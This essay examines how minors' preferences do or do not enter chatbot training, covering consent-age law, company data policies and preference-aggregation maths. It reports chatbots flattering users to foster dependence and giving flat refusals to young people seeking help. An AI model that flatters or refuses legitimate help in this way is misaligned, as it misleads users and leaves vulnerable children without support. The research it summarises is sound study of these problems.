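| Collection of data by online services for children | United States | A parent must consent if the child is under 13 |
| Medical treatment | England | 16; Gillick competence below that |
| Medical treatment | South Africa | Over 12, with sufficient maturity |
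| Medical treatment | Ontario, Canada | No age limit; the law presumes that everyone is capable |
| Voting | Most countries | 18 |
| Voting | Austria and Brazil | 16 |

Different age rules for voting and medical consent are not necessarily inconsistent, because they serve different purposes. Testing each person's competence to vote would let officials choose the voters, whereas a doctor already examines each patient and can assess competence with little extra work.

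UNICEF's *Growing with Rights*, which describes the Ontario and South African rules, gives a practical reason for fixed ages that applies well to chatbots. It is much like Brighouse's: someone selling fireworks cannot reliably judge what a child understands.

Another reason for setting age limits is that a child may fully understand a decision and still be unable to resist pressure. This supports a minimum marriage age of 18, even for a 17-year-old who knows exactly what marriage involves. The same argument could justify an age limit for romantic chatbots, even for a 13-year-old who understands what they are, because the company has far more control over the relationship than the child does.

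A fixed age can still allow exceptions. The UN committee wants countries to set ages at which children can make their own health decisions, without excluding younger children who show they are capable. Tennessee's presumptions worked similarly, with age determining who had to prove what. A chatbot could also start with a default for the user's age and relax it given good evidence of maturity.

### What a Gillick-style assessment would require of a chatbot

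The girl who asked about contraception was 16. In England, a 1969 statute lets 16- and 17-year-olds consent to treatment, so she wouldn't need to be Gillick competent. Suppose instead that she is 15, asks a chatbot which method would suit her, and says her parents mustn't know.

| What the assessor needs to know | What a doctor can do | What a chatbot has |
|---|---|---|
| Her age | Check her medical record | A birth date she entered, or an estimate |
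| Whether she understands the advice | Ask her to explain it and watch her answer | Her typed explanation, which she could have copied |
| Whether someone is pressuring her | See her alone and ask about her partner | Her account, possibly typed with him beside her |
| Whether she could tell her parents | Discuss it, perhaps over several visits | Her description of them |
| Whether her health would suffer without help | Take a history and examine her | Whatever symptoms and history she mentions |
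| What is in her best interests | Use professional judgement and arrange follow-up | General medical knowledge and her messages |

The chatbot can do some of this by asking patient, open questions, and a girl may tell it things she would be too embarrassed to tell a doctor. But unlike a doctor, it can't see that she looks frightened or that an older man has come with her.

Collecting more evidence would create another problem, because a questionnaire about her sex life would give a company very sensitive data. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child wants states to prohibit emotional inference that manipulates children or interferes with their freedom of thought, and a system that tried to infer her maturity or emotional state from her messages would come close to that practice.

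Many of her questions don't require an assessment, because a chatbot that explains how the pill works isn't prescribing it. The UN committee holds that adolescents should have confidential medical counselling at any age, and by that standard she can have accurate facts without proving anything. The committee also wants trained people to provide online health services under regulated oversight, so a general-purpose chatbot doesn't automatically qualify as a counselling service. If she asked an AI agent to order the pills, someone would have to assess her, and a doctor or pharmacist is much better placed to do that than the agent.

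The diet plan shows a different weakness in testing a child's understanding. A 14-year-old who is developing an eating disorder may know more about calories than her parents do and could pass such a test, but the danger lies in why she wants to lose weight. For a request like that, a cautious default for her age is probably safer than trying to assess her, provided that it still lets her get help.

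### The costs of protecting too little or too much

Caution also has drawbacks, which UNICEF's *Growing with Rights* discusses at length. It distinguishes harm, which is actual damage, from risk, which combines the likelihood and severity of damage. Too little protection exposes children to exploitation and to the results of their own inexperience, but too much can deprive them of information and of practice in judging risks, and may also teach them to hide what they do.

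The evidence on overprotection is mixed. In a survey of 248 American parents, strict limits on teenagers' digital use were associated with problematic internet use, while active monitoring within a close relationship was not. Parents may impose strict limits after a problem appears, so the direction of cause is unclear. A study in Ghana, Malawi and South Africa found that well-meant restrictions on girls' digital access had become a substantial barrier to their education. In the Netherlands, 11-year-olds with overprotective parents had more behavioural problems and did worse at school, but these differences had largely faded by 16. The lasting damage may therefore be smaller than critics of cautious parents suggest.

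All of this concerns parents, who can loosen a rule next week if it isn't working. A company's rule may last longer and affect millions of children, so it matters more if the rule is too strict or too lenient.

The researchers also separate protections that apply at every age, such as those against violence and sexual exploitation, from those that should relax as a child matures. Protecting the 13-year-old from sexual role-play belongs to the first group. Limits on sharing the facts about contraception belong to the second, as do limits on much of what a chatbot might say about friendship, drugs or upsetting news.

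Listening to minors won't necessarily mean fewer restrictions. For *Growing with Rights*, Queen's University Belfast ran discussion groups with more than 150 children in 17 countries. Many said they valued adult guidance, and some worried about making a bad decision alone. They objected more to adults deciding without asking them. The researchers also cite a British survey in which half of 16- to 24-year-olds thought they had spent too much time on social media when younger, with regret most common among those who had started youngest. This is some evidence of the later judgement that Dworkin's argument depends on, though it concerns social media and relies on memory.

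### Which duties bind states and which reach companies

The convention directly binds only the states that have ratified it. A company such as OpenAI or Google acquires a legal duty when a state passes a law or a regulator applies one.

Article 3 mentions private welfare institutions, and General comment No. 14 includes among them for-profit businesses that provide services critical to children's rights, either on the government's behalf or alongside its own services. A counselling chatbot that a public health service offers to schools might qualify, but a general-purpose chatbot probably wouldn't. In either case, the state is responsible for meeting the treaty's obligations and must ensure that private decision-makers consider children's interests.

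General comment No. 25 is more specific about how states should regulate digital companies. States should require them to assess how their products affect children's rights and to publish the results, and should investigate and punish abuses. The committee says that businesses themselves "should respect children's rights", but it cannot fine those that don't.

The UN's most direct requests to AI developers are in ITU's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child*, which the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecommunications agency, issued in November 2025 with the committee, UNICEF and other bodies. It asks developers to:

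- audit their systems regularly and assess the effects on children's rights, including by trying to provoke failures;
- explain how their systems work and give children an easy way to report problems;
- build safeguards against "unhealthy emotional attachment" into AI that mimics human interaction;
- collect only the data they need, with a parent's informed consent;
- involve a diverse group of children in designing, developing, deploying and reviewing AI models.

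The statement is more tentative on age assurance, meaning any method of establishing a user's age or age band. States "can consider" requiring it where necessary and proportionate.

The request to involve children in reviewing models is the clearest support in these UN documents for letting minors influence how a chatbot behaves. It doesn't specify whether they should advise on rules, compare answers as adult raters do, or do something else. The documents also don't define "unhealthy" attachment, so a developer could apply the term to the 13-year-old's nightly romance or only to a child who has stopped seeing friends.

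The demand for parental consent fits poorly with the committee's own position. General comment No. 25 allows a child to consent to data processing herself, depending on her age and capacity. A 15-year-old who needed her mother's permission before a chatbot could process a question about contraception would lose the privacy she wanted.

The ITU statement is a set of recommendations to developers, despite its use of "must" and "shall". Its request for audits rests on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which aren't binding either. Many of the largest chatbot developers are American, and the US government has no duty under the convention to regulate them. Britain and France do have that duty towards children who use the products there, but a British child would need a British law to rely on against a company whose chatbot ignores her interests.

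## How minors' preferences enter training data, or are kept out

The UN agencies have asked developers to involve children in reviewing AI models. This would be a considerable change, because almost all the people who compare answers during training are adults. Minors mostly influence training through their own accounts, when they rate an answer or when a company trains on their conversations. The share of training data that comes from minors is not public.

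### Paid raters

Developers usually find raters through contractors or online work platforms. The large platforms, including Upwork, Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, require workers to be at least 18. One of the few published age breakdowns of raters is for InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model and direct forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, and 19 answered a survey. None of the 19 was a minor, about a quarter were 18 to 24, and nearly half were 25 to 34.

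In 2023 Wired reported that teenagers in Pakistan and elsewhere had done data-labelling work on adult-only platforms, for example by signing up with a relative's details. Because these workers are registered as adults, a developer can't use their judgements to learn what teenagers prefer.

There are good reasons for the age limit. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that safety and moderation workers face long exposure to disturbing material. A few 16-year-old raters would also have less influence than it might seem, because raters follow the developer's guidance.

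An adult rater can try to pick the answer that would be best for a teenager, but the data won't show that she did. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired and can't concentrate. One rater may want to put accuracy first, another to send the user to a doctor, and another to calm him down. Each would choose a different answer, and the data records only the choice. If a rater chooses the cautious reply to a request for diet advice, the developer can't tell whether she pictured a 14-year-old or dislikes diets in general.

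The problem remains when an AI model is the rater, because the influence goes to whoever wrote the principles it applies and whoever trained it.

### Public datasets and consultations

Several projects have tried to collect preferences from a wider range of people than the usual raters. PRISM, a dataset that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, contains conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 AI models, along with the participants' ratings. It records each participant's age band, and the youngest band is 18 to 24.

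In 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude chatbot, ran Collective Constitutional AI with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. About 1,000 American adults proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals, and Anthropic trained a model on the result. In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in various countries to rank answers to contentious prompts for its collective alignment project, then compared their rankings with its Model Spec. OpenAI's project also appears to have recruited only adults.

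The largest of these datasets is Community Alignment, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) describe in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. It has 233,319 comparisons from people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and the researchers balanced the samples by age, gender and ethnicity. The age balancing probably didn't bring in any 15-year-olds, because it only adjusts the mix of people a project recruits, and survey firms normally draw national samples from adults.

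Recruiting teenagers would solve only part of the problem, because people can choose only among the answers they are shown. Before building the dataset, Zhang and colleagues gave 15,000 people everyday prompts and had them choose between answers selected to express different values. They then collected 21 AI models' answers to the same prompts. The models' English answers were nearly all secular and focused on personal autonomy, and matched only 41% of people's preferences. In 60 to 80% of cases, none of a model's four answers reflected traditional values, or none put security first.

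The researchers got a wider range of answers by asking a single model to write four that represented diverse values. The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with one that put security first rose from 30% to 53%. Models trained on comparisons made this way learned a wider range of preferences than models trained on answers drawn from all 21 models.

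The study didn't test differences between teenagers and adults, but the same thing could happen with those differences. If all the candidate replies to a photograph of algebra homework are complete solutions, a boy who would rather have a hint can't show that by choosing among them, and the developer would conclude that he likes complete solutions.

### Ratings and chats from minors' accounts

ChatGPT occasionally shows a user two answers and asks which is better. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) describe such choices as a plentiful alternative to paid ratings, and users as the best judges of answers to their own questions. The second claim is convincing when a teenager asks for a film to watch, but less so when a 14-year-old asks for a diet plan, since she knows what she wants but may not know the risks.

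At OpenAI, a teen's conversations can be used for training by default. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* explains that training is on for personal accounts unless the user turns it off, and mentions no general exception for teens. If a parent links an account to the teen's, the parent takes over the setting. It starts as on, according to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, and the teen can't change it while the accounts are linked. (Either of them can end the link, but OpenAI notifies the parent if the teen does.)

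The default seems to have changed. An older version of OpenAI's help page *Parental controls in ChatGPT* listed it as off, but Bonifacic (2026) reported in *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen* that it was on by September 2026. Parents who read the earlier page may therefore be wrong about what happens to their child's chats.

Even after a user opts out of training, OpenAI may train on an entire conversation if the user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on a response, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. The company describes no exception for linked teens. A 15-year-old whose father has turned training off could apparently still contribute a long conversation about contraception by marking one answer as bad.

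Google's Keep Activity setting, which saves Gemini chats and allows Google to train on them, is on by default for people aged 18 or over, according to Google's help pages. Google (2025) said in March that users under 18 could choose to turn on an earlier version of the setting. Children under 13 can't use the setting, and Google told parents that it wouldn't train on their children's chats, according to Android Authority's *Google Gemini is coming for your children*.

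Google's guide for parents says that a child can mark an answer as bad. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), when someone with Keep Activity off sends feedback, Google can use it to improve its models, along with that person's last 24 hours of chats. The guide doesn't explain whether this also applies to children.

In the European Union, Meta trains AI on adults' public posts and on conversations with its chatbot, according to its announcement *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025). It excludes public data from the accounts of under-18s, but the announcement gives no age limit for chatbot conversations. Meta may also train on messages that people choose to share with its AI features, so a teenager's message could presumably be included if a friend shared it.

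Other companies have kept minors out. Microsoft said in 2024 that it wouldn't train on the conversations of signed-in Copilot users under 18. Anthropic has required Claude users to be at least 18, so any training data from a 16-year-old user would be treated as an adult's.

Whether a minor's conversations can be used for training depends on the product as well as the company. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on conversations in its education workspaces. If a 15-year-old asks an algebra question in such a workspace and then asks it again on his own account, only the second conversation is likely to be available for training.

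#### Whose judgement a conversation carries

A company can train on a minor's conversation without training on the minor's preference. At Google, human reviewers read some of the chats, judge whether the answers were inaccurate, harmful or poor, and suggest better ones. When a 16-year-old has opted in, an adult may therefore be the one who judges the answers to their questions. This might be the best arrangement for questions about a dangerous diet, but a stranger is less likely to know what would help a teenager who has fallen out with a friend.

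Reviewers may not know that a user is 16. Google disconnects chats from accounts before sending them to outside reviewers, and OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data. These privacy measures are sensible, but they could also remove the user's age. None of the companies says in its explanation whether an age band stays attached to a rating.

Quality checks could remove some minors' ratings as well. Since users have no particular reason to answer carefully, Cai and Li propose a way to identify those who click at random. The company shows answers from a stronger and a weaker model and tracks how often each user picks the stronger one. In their simplest version,

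$$P(\text{user picks the stronger model}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

where *μ* is how often careful people prefer the stronger model and *η*, between 0 and 1, is the user's attentiveness. If *μ* is 70%, someone who picks the stronger model 70% of the time gets an *η* of 1, and someone who picks it half the time gets 0.

Suppose a 13-year-old reads every answer closely but finds the stronger model long-winded, and so prefers the weaker one on half of his questions. His estimated *η* is 0, so the filter treats his choices as random and discards them. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or accounting for their questions when people ask different things. Grouping by age might keep his ratings in the data, if the company still had a record of his age. There is no sign that any chatbot company uses this filter, but other filters that judge raters by their agreement with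 the majority would have a similar weakness.

### What privacy law allows

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule, the US rule on parental consent for under-13s. It amended the rule in 2025 and gave most companies until April 2026 to comply. A service now needs separate parental consent to pass a child's data to another company, unless doing so is integral to the service. The FTC said that disclosing data to train or develop AI isn't integral.

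Training is still allowed if a parent agrees to it. The separate consent concerns disclosure to others, so a developer that trains its own model on chats it already holds comes under the ordinary requirements for notice and consent. It can't keep the data indefinitely, and must delete it once it is no longer reasonably necessary for the purpose it was collected for.

Two earlier cases show what companies risk when they mishandle children's data. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers settled FTC charges that Kurbo, its weight-loss app for children, had collected data without proper parental consent. It paid $1.5 million and had to destroy the data and any algorithms built from it. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million over claims that it had kept children's Alexa voice recordings indefinitely. Amazon had argued that the recordings helped improve Alexa's speech recognition,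 but three FTC commissioners wrote that machine learning was no excuse for breaking the law. Having to destroy a large chatbot model would cost far more than either fine, so developers have a strong reason to avoid young children's data.

The US federal children's privacy rule doesn't cover teenagers, so it doesn't require anyone to ask a 14-year-old's parents before using her chats for training by default.

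European law covers everyone under 18, but less specifically. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a company needs a legal basis for using personal data. If it relies on consent, a parent must give it for a child below the country's age limit. But for training, companies often rely on their "legitimate interests", as Google does when it uses Gemini chats to improve its models. They then don't need a parent's permission, but they must weigh those interests against the user's, with particular care if the user is a child. The user has a right to object. Using information about health or sex life usually requires explicit consent, so conversations about diets or contraception are especially risky to train on.

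Privacy protections therefore reduce minors' influence on the models as well as the risk to them. A developer could avoid much of this conflict by recruiting a panel of teenagers, with their own and their parents' agreement, and asking them to compare answers to invented questions. The teenagers wouldn't have to reveal anything about their own lives, and the developer would know their ages. A small panel would be enough to detect large differences. If 90% of teenagers and 35% of adults prefer a certain answer, a developer would almost certainly detect the difference with 50 randomly chosen people from each group. Studying smaller differences, or comparing 13-year-olds with 17-year-olds, would require more people.

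### What happens when ages are pooled

Suppose that a user tells a chatbot, "My best friend has stopped talking to me." Answer A asks what happened, and answer B lists five things to try. Teens make up 20% of the raters, and 90% of them prefer A. Only 35% of the adults do. (The figures are invented.) If nobody records the raters' ages, the share preferring A is

$$0.2 \times 0.90 + 0.8 \times 0.35 = 0.46$$

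The Bradley–Terry formula turns this into a difference between the two answers' scores:

$$r(A) - r(B) = \ln\frac{0.46}{0.54} \approx -0.16$$

B wins narrowly. Without teenage raters, the difference would have been about −0.62. The teenagers' ratings greatly narrowed the gap but didn't change the result, so a developer could truthfully say that it trains on teenagers' feedback even though the model still favours the answer that nine in ten of them rejected.

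The narrow margin doesn't mean that the chatbot will give answer A nearly half the time. In the usual method, training raises the score while limiting how far the chatbot moves from its starting point. If the chatbot was equally likely to give either answer at first, the ideal result is

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = e^{(r(A)-r(B))/\beta}$$

where *β* sets the strength of the limit. With *β* at 1, A appears 46% of the time. With *β* at 0.1 it appears 17% of the time, and at 0.05 only 4%. Strong training can nearly eliminate an answer that almost half the raters wanted.

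Giving the teens' ratings more weight changes the result once their share, *w*, is large enough:

$$0.90w + 0.35(1 - w) > 0.5$$

A wins if *w* is more than about 27%, and the 65% of adults who preferred B then get the answer they didn't want. Whether teens should have that extra weight is an ethical question, but as long as everyone gets the same answer, changing the weights only changes which group loses.

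| Which answer people get | Teens who get the one they prefer | Adults who do | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| B for all | 10% | 65% | 54% |
| A for all | 90% | 35% | 46% |
| A or B at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A for teens, B for adults | 90% | 65% | 70% |

Answering by age gives the teens what most of them want without making the adults worse off. In training, this means adding the age group to the prompt so the reward model can learn separate scores for each group. It learns to score A about 2.2 higher than B for teens, and B about 0.62 higher than A for adults. The gain depends on the service identifying the teens and on the model using that information. Even then, one teen in ten and about a third of the adults still get the answer they like less.

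The example assumes that teens are a minority of those rating this kind of question, but when ratings come from users, their share will vary by subject. Most people who photograph school algebra problems are probably school students. If teens gave 80% of the ratings on such requests, and the two groups' preferences were the same as before, A would win with 79%. The worry is then almost the reverse, that training could reward complete homework solutions simply because students click on them. Pooling hides teenagers' preferences most on questions that people of all ages ask, such as those about diets, friendship or sleep.

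### Hidden context and the Borda count

Age is one example of what Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell call "hidden context", in a paper on preference learning published in 2024. The term covers anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the data, such as who the rater is or which instructions she followed. They proved that ordinary reward-model training with hidden context ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule named after an eighteenth-century French mathematician. An answer's Borda count is, in effect, its average share of the vote against the alternatives:

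$$\text{BC}(a) = \text{average over the alternatives } b \text{ of } P(a \text{ preferred to } b)$$

This follows from how the Bradley–Terry formula fits the data. Training adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, so an answer that wins more comparisons overall ends up with a higher score. (The result assumes that every pair of answers is equally likely to come up.)

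With two answers, the Borda count gives the same result as a majority vote, but adding a third can change their order. Suppose the developer adds answer C, which just tells the user to talk to an adult. Of all the raters, 90% prefer A to C, but only 60% prefer B to C. A's Borda count is the average of 46% and 90%, or 68%. B's is the average of 54% and 60%, or 57%. A, the teens' favourite, now has the higher score because the developer happened to include an unpopular third answer, although nobody has changed their mind and most people still prefer B to A.

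The Borda count also ignores how much people care. In the researchers' example, a chatbot helps high-school students with college admissions. Information about grants for low-income families matters enormously to a few students, while the wealthier majority find it irrelevant and choose other answers. Training on their choices can teach the chatbot to leave the grants out. In the same way, a chatbot could learn to omit confidential information about contraception that a girl badly needs, because many adults mildly prefer a reply without it.

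As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues train the reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer. A wide range is a sign that something unrecorded is dividing the raters. The developer can then favour answers that score reasonably well even at the low end of their range. In their experiments, this made a model less likely to comply with disguised harmful requests. With the diet plan, a wide range could prompt someone to investigate, but it wouldn't show that age was the cause.

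### Later work on plural preferences

Some researchers try to find the groups in the data without being told who belongs to which. MaxMin-RLHF, proposed by Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues in 2024, sorts raters into groups with similar preferences, trains a reward model for each group, and then trains the chatbot to do as well as possible for the worst-served group. In the example above, if the method correctly separated teens from adults and had to pick one answer for everyone, it would pick A, because A's worst-served group is adults, 35% of whom are satisfied, while the other answer satisfies only 10% of teens. If it could vary its answer, it would choose between the two at random and satisfy half of each group. But the groups it finds may not match ages, since the algorithm might instead separate people who like short answers from people who like long ones.

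Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, goes further and proposes adapting the model to each user. The argument rests partly on Arrow's impossibility theorem, a 1950 result showing that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Gârbacea concedes that the theorem doesn't apply directly to reward models, which use scores, but argues that any way of pooling the preferences of people who disagree still involves a choice of values.

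One method that Gârbacea describes splits the score into a part shared by all users and a part specific to each. Another gives the model the user's stated preferences and past conversations, without retraining it. Either could help the teen who would rather have the five suggestions and would be poorly served by a rule for all teens. Gârbacea reports gains of 15 to 30% over non-personalised models on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised writing and prediction. Those tasks, such as writing a headline in someone's style, are very different from advising a 14-year-old about her weight.

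Personalisation also relies heavily on momentary choices. A system that adapts to the 13-year-old with a chatbot girlfriend would learn from his nightly conversations that he wants more romance, and could get better at providing it. Gârbacea acknowledges the risk of manipulation and proposes safety limits that apply to every user, whatever their preferences. Limits loose enough for a 40-year-old may still allow the romance, so somebody would have to set stricter ones for the boy.

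## The case for and against giving minors' views weight

Whoever sets stricter limits for the 13-year-old with a chatbot girlfriend has to decide whether to ask him, and other teenagers, first. The argument for asking them and letting their answers affect the result has three premises:

1. People should have a say in the rules that affect them.
2. A chatbot's rules affect the minors who use it.
3. The adults who speak for minors don't reliably report what minors want.

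Minors' own views should therefore have some weight. The argument doesn't specify how much.

Political theorists call the first premise the principle of affected interests. The principle is attractive, but Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that, taken strictly, it would give almost everyone a vote on almost everything, since nearly any decision could affect anyone. In 2010 Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey proposed a more manageable version, in which a person's power over a decision is proportional to her stake in it. By that standard, the 16-year-old who needs contraception has a stronger claim over how a chatbot answers her questions about it than a 60-year-old rater who will never ask any.

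A few companies write the rules for most of the chatbots in use, so users who dislike those rules can't switch as easily as a café's customers can. This weakens the argument that a chatbot developer, like a café changing its menu, needn't consult its customers. Adult users don't vote on the rules either, but raters of their own generation make choices that shape the model. A developer that trains on adults' preferences because adults use its product has the same reason to find out what its teenage users prefer.

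Given how many minors use chatbots, the second premise is hardly in doubt. The third is an empirical claim, and the argument depends on it. If parents or psychologists could predict exactly what a teenager would say, a developer could ask them and leave the teenager alone. (Archard and Skivenes would object even then, because they think a child has a right to take part.)

### Whether adults know what minors want

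A proxy, meaning an adult whose judgement stands in for a minor's, can report what the minor wants or judge what would be good for her. The third premise is only about reporting what she wants, but most studies test judgements of what would be good for her or mix the two.

In *What Parents Can See* (2026), Berkane, Bischops and colleagues compared what teenagers and parents write about AI companions on Reddit. They collected 1,628 posts from January 2023 to July 2026, 1,489 from two forums for teenagers and 139 from six forums for parents. They drew up 20 themes, checked an AI model's work against their own, and then had the model apply the themes to every post.

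| Theme | Teenagers' posts | Parents' posts |
|---|---|---|
| Use for emotional support or advice | 31% | 19% |
| Use for romance or sex | 25% | 36% |
| Risk: sexual or age-inappropriate content | 6% | 47% |
| Risk: attachment or dependence | 19% | 16% |
| Benefit: emotional support | 27% | 5% |

Berkane and colleagues attribute these differences to what parents can see. Parents can notice hours of late-night chatting without reading the conversation, so they mention dependence nearly as often as teenagers do. Sexual messages stand out when a parent scrolls through a chat log. A complaint about a fight with a friend looks like any other conversation, so parents tend to miss it. Some teenagers also objected to chatbots' remarks about ideal body shapes, which no parent mentioned. A developer that asked only parents might not learn of this problem, which matters a good deal to a 14-year-old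 who wants to lose ten kilos.

The comparison is rough. Parents often post on these forums after discovering something alarming, which probably inflates the figure for sexual content, and some were writing about small children. Nobody verified that the people on the teenagers' forums were teenagers. The 5% in the last row represents only seven posts, but the gap between 5% and 27% is much too wide to be chance. Parents may know about the emotional support but see no reason to post about it.

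Showing parents and children the same replies gives a fairer comparison. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) did this in *I am here for you* with 284 American parent-child pairs, with children aged 11 to 15. Everyone read two short conversations between a chatbot and a pupil whose ideas for a group project had been ignored by classmates. In one, the chatbot talks like a loyal friend and promises to always be there. In the other, it gives similar advice in a plainer tone and points out that AI doesn't have feelings.

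Among adolescents, 66.8% preferred the friendly version and 13.8% the plain one. Among parents, 53.4% preferred the friendly version and 28.8% the plain one. The rest of each group liked both equally. These figures exclude 31 adolescents and 19 parents who wanted neither or weren't sure. Parents' choices were therefore a fair guide to what most adolescents wanted, but a worse guide to what each one wanted. The totals imply that at least 15% of parents chose differently from their own child. The true figure could be much higher, because the paper compares parents and adolescents only as groups.

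The researchers also didn't ask parents to guess their child's choice. A father who picks the plain chatbot for his daughter may know that she would pick the other one. The EU survey in which far more parents than young people reported AI companionship comes closer to testing what parents know, but it covers behaviour rather than wishes.

Parents are least neutral on privacy, since they are often the people a teenager wants it from. In *Families' Vision of Generative AI Agents for Household Safety* (2025), 13 pairs of parents and children worked out how AI agents might help keep a family safe. The parents worried more about privacy in general, while the children wanted control over how information about their safety reached their parents. The sample is very small, but the conflict is familiar.

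#### Experts as proxies

Experts have met many more children than most parents have, and have less of a personal stake. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, interviewed eight parents and 13 people with a background in developmental psychology. The participants read extracts from conversations donated by 11 users, aged 13 to 21, of Character.AI, a site where people talk to invented characters.

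Parents tended to treat a single mention of suicide or flirting as high risk. The experts paid more attention to how often a subject came up and whether the young person was becoming dependent. Parents wanted notifications about sex, drugs and bullying, but the experts mostly wanted to alert adults only in a crisis.

Both groups were divided over romance. Twelve participants, five of them parents, accepted some romantic role-play as practice for real relationships. Many thought crushes and flirting were suitable at 12 or 13, and participants strongly agreed that sexually explicit content was wrong for any minor. Six others rejected romance with a chatbot for everyone under 18. These counts are approximate, because the two camps as described include nine parents and the study interviewed only eight. A developer that follows adults' views instead of teenagers' would therefore still have to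 choose which adults to follow.

For *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 social workers, therapists and other practitioners who work directly with vulnerable young people. Each assessed chatbots' replies to two or three invented messages. In one message, a 14-year-old asks for gift ideas for a 33-year-old partner. A practitioner criticised a reply that helped with the gift and ignored the age difference. Practitioners also criticised flat refusals, which child-safety tests usually count as safe. They feared that a child who had finally asked for help would conclude that none was available.

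A 14-year-old in that relationship might not have seen the problem, which is a good reason to keep experts involved. But one practitioner also predicted that such a child wouldn't ring a sexual assault helpline, because the name implies violence. The study didn't include any teenagers who could confirm this.

#### Evidence that proxies can work

A Norwegian experiment counts against the third premise. In *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service*, Skjuve, Følstad and Brandtzaeg (2026) showed 31 health professionals and 123 pupils aged 16 to 20 real questions that young people had sent to a government advice service. Each question came with two answers, one by a professional and one by GPT-4, the model then behind ChatGPT. Participants didn't know which was which.

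After correction for multiple comparisons, the pupils and professionals didn't differ significantly in how understanding, relevant, clear or useful they rated the answers. Among the pupils, 52% recommended ChatGPT's answers and 19% recommended the human answers, compared with 42% and 35% of the professionals.

With only 31 professionals, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The margin of error on the ten-point gap for ChatGPT is about 20 points either way. Some of the pupils were adults, and the researchers left out eating disorders, sexual abuse and suicidal thoughts to protect participants. Still, the result suggests that an experienced professional may be an adequate stand-in for a 17-year-old on everyday worries.

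The third premise is therefore well supported for emotional support and privacy, and weaker for ordinary advice. Research on child safety relies on adults as proxies in any case. For *CAREBench* (2026), a set of safety tests, parents and other adult reviewers judged replies in 802 pairwise comparisons. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), a parent, someone expecting a child and an adult without children made the overall preference judgements. Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth*, cite an earlier review which found that adults often define what "safe" means in this field. Tests built this way are probably better at detecting sexual content than replies that let down a lonely teenager.

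### Objections and replies

#### Minors lack competence

The research on "hot" decisions is a good reason not to let a 13-year-old decide whether he may have a chatbot girlfriend, but not a reason to avoid asking him about the chatbot. Even if he is a poor judge of the rule, he may be the only person who can explain why he goes back to it every night.

Teenagers also raise many of the risks themselves. The risk that came up most often in the teenagers' Reddit posts was attachment and dependence. Adolescents in *AI Is Turning Too Human* (2026) questioned how much of their thinking they should hand over to AI, and whether chatbots were still just tools. In *From Efficiency to Meaning* (2026), adolescents imagined AI that helped them manage their health. They wanted it to offer several options and leave the decision to them, but they strongly preferred a human doctor for a final diagnosis. Teenagers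 who take part in research about AI may be more thoughtful than average, so these studies don't show that most 14-year-olds reason this way.

#### Ratings reward flattery

People like replies that agree with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people preferred chatbots that validated them unconditionally, even though the validation could impair their judgement. In an experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one and one that challenged them. When they chose which to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance.

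Neither study singled out minors, so this is a problem with ratings in general and doesn't justify excluding only the young. But it is more worrying for teenagers, because Kim and colleagues found that adolescents who preferred the friendly chatbot had worse family relationships and more anxiety than those who preferred the plain one. The first group's average anxiety score was 51 and the second's was 45, on a scale where the typical young person scores 50. Training on teenagers' choices could therefore give friendliness the most weight where it is riskiest. Kim and colleagues measured participants only once, so their study can't show whether friendly chatbots make anyone more dependent.

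Developers may get less flattery if they ask users "Which answer helped more?" instead of "Which do you prefer?" People who chose the flattering AI often said that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. The adolescents in Kim and colleagues' experiment liked the friendly chatbot more, but didn't rate it significantly more helpful. Treating return visits as a sign of preference would be worse than asking either question.

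It also matters when minors are asked for their views. *Open Problem* (Hallitschke, Dissanayake and Nguyen, 2026) describes a trial with nearly 1,000 high-school maths students. Compared with a group without AI, students who practised with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher during practice but 17% lower in a later exam taken without AI. A third group practised with a version that gave hints, and their exam scores didn't differ significantly from those of the group without AI. Students asked for ratings during practice might well have preferred the chatbot that was harming their results. Ratings collected after the exam would have been better informed.

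#### Adults or companies could manipulate the result

An open vote among teenagers is easy to distort. If 100 real teenagers voted 60 to 40 against romantic role-play, 21 adults posing as teenagers could reverse the result. Even careful research has a similar problem. Kim and colleagues recruited parents online and had them pass a link to their child, so a parent could have filled in both surveys.

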